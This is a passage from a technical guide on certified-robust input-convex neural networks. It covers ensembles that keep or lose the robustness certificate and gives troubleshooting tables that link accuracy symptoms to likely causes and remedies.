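**Gated ensembles.** Sivaprasad and colleagues also used boosting to train three convex networks per architecture, focusing each new network's training on the images the previous ones misclassified. A gating network then weighted their predictions. On CIFAR-10, this raised the convex all-convolutional network's accuracy from 90.6% to 92.8%, matching the ordinary version, and the convex DenseNet's from 91.1% to 93.3%, still below the ordinary DenseNet's 94.1%. A perfect gate, which always picked a network with the right answer if there was one, would have reached 96.3% and 97.2%.

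A trained gate of this kind invalidates the certificate, but three other ways of combining convex networks with a single score keep it:

- **Add the scores with fixed, nonnegative weights.** The sum is convex and the usual formula applies, but class 2 is still one convex region.
- **Predict class 1 only if every score is positive.** Anderson and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits had this form. If two experts certify an input at radii of 0.5 and 0.8, both scores stay positive within 0.5, so the smaller radius is valid for the whole ensemble.
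- **Let a linear gate choose exactly one expert.** The distance at which the gate could switch is easy to calculate. It is the chosen expert's lead over each rival in the gate's scores, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their gate weights. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances and the chosen expert's own radius.

When one convex region is too simple, the most natural replacement is to require every score to be positive, because this adds regions for class 2 without a gate. This approach is less flexible than the experts that Sivaprasad and colleagues use, and it is unknown whether it would recover as much accuracy on images.

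| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Does the certificate survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal initialization with negative biases | Units that never switch or nearly copy each other | Yes |
| ELU | Loss of negative values in hidden layers | Yes, if its scale is at most 1 |
| Whitening | Correlated or badly scaled inputs | Yes, with the slope measured in the raw input |
| Wider first layer | Too few boundaries | Yes |
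| Max-pooling or maximum units | Too little depth to compute a maximum | Yes |
| Batch normalization scales of any sign | Restricted training | No |
| Second convex score | One region is too simple | Not with the closed formula |
| Gated ensemble | One region is too simple | No, unless the gate has a certificate too |
| Ensemble in which every score must be positive | One region is too simple | Yes, with the smallest radius |
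| Feature map | One region is too simple, or the classes are in the wrong order | Yes, after dividing by its Lipschitz constant |

### From symptom to likely cause

The tests are best run from the top of this table down, because the early ones take little compute and can make the later ones unnecessary. Several causes may be present at once, so the comparison with the unconstrained twin is worth repeating after each fix.

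| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The unconstrained twin is no more accurate | Too little data, a small network or a poor training schedule | Fix these before changing anything about convexity |
| Before training, most later units never switch off, or their correlations exceed 0.9 | Poor initialization | Log-normal weights and negative biases |
| A perceptron with passthrough connections can't memorise 200 images | Poor optimisation or a programming error | Check the clipping and the learning rate |
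| The network memorises 200 images but not the full set, and accuracy rises with width or depth | Too few units or layers | A wider first layer, then maximum units |
| Training accuracy is much higher than test accuracy, and more data help | Overfitting | Augmentation, early stopping or a larger Jacobian penalty |
| Distance to the class 2 hull beats the trained network on validation images | Training has missed a better convex region | A new initialization or a longer schedule |
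| Accuracy changes sharply when the sensitive class is swapped | The shape of the data suits only one order | A feature map |
| A second convex score raises both training and test accuracy | One convex region is too simple | A feature map, or an ensemble in which every score must be positive |
| With more data, training accuracy falls and test accuracy levels off well below the twin's | No convex region fits the population | A feature map, or a different certified method |
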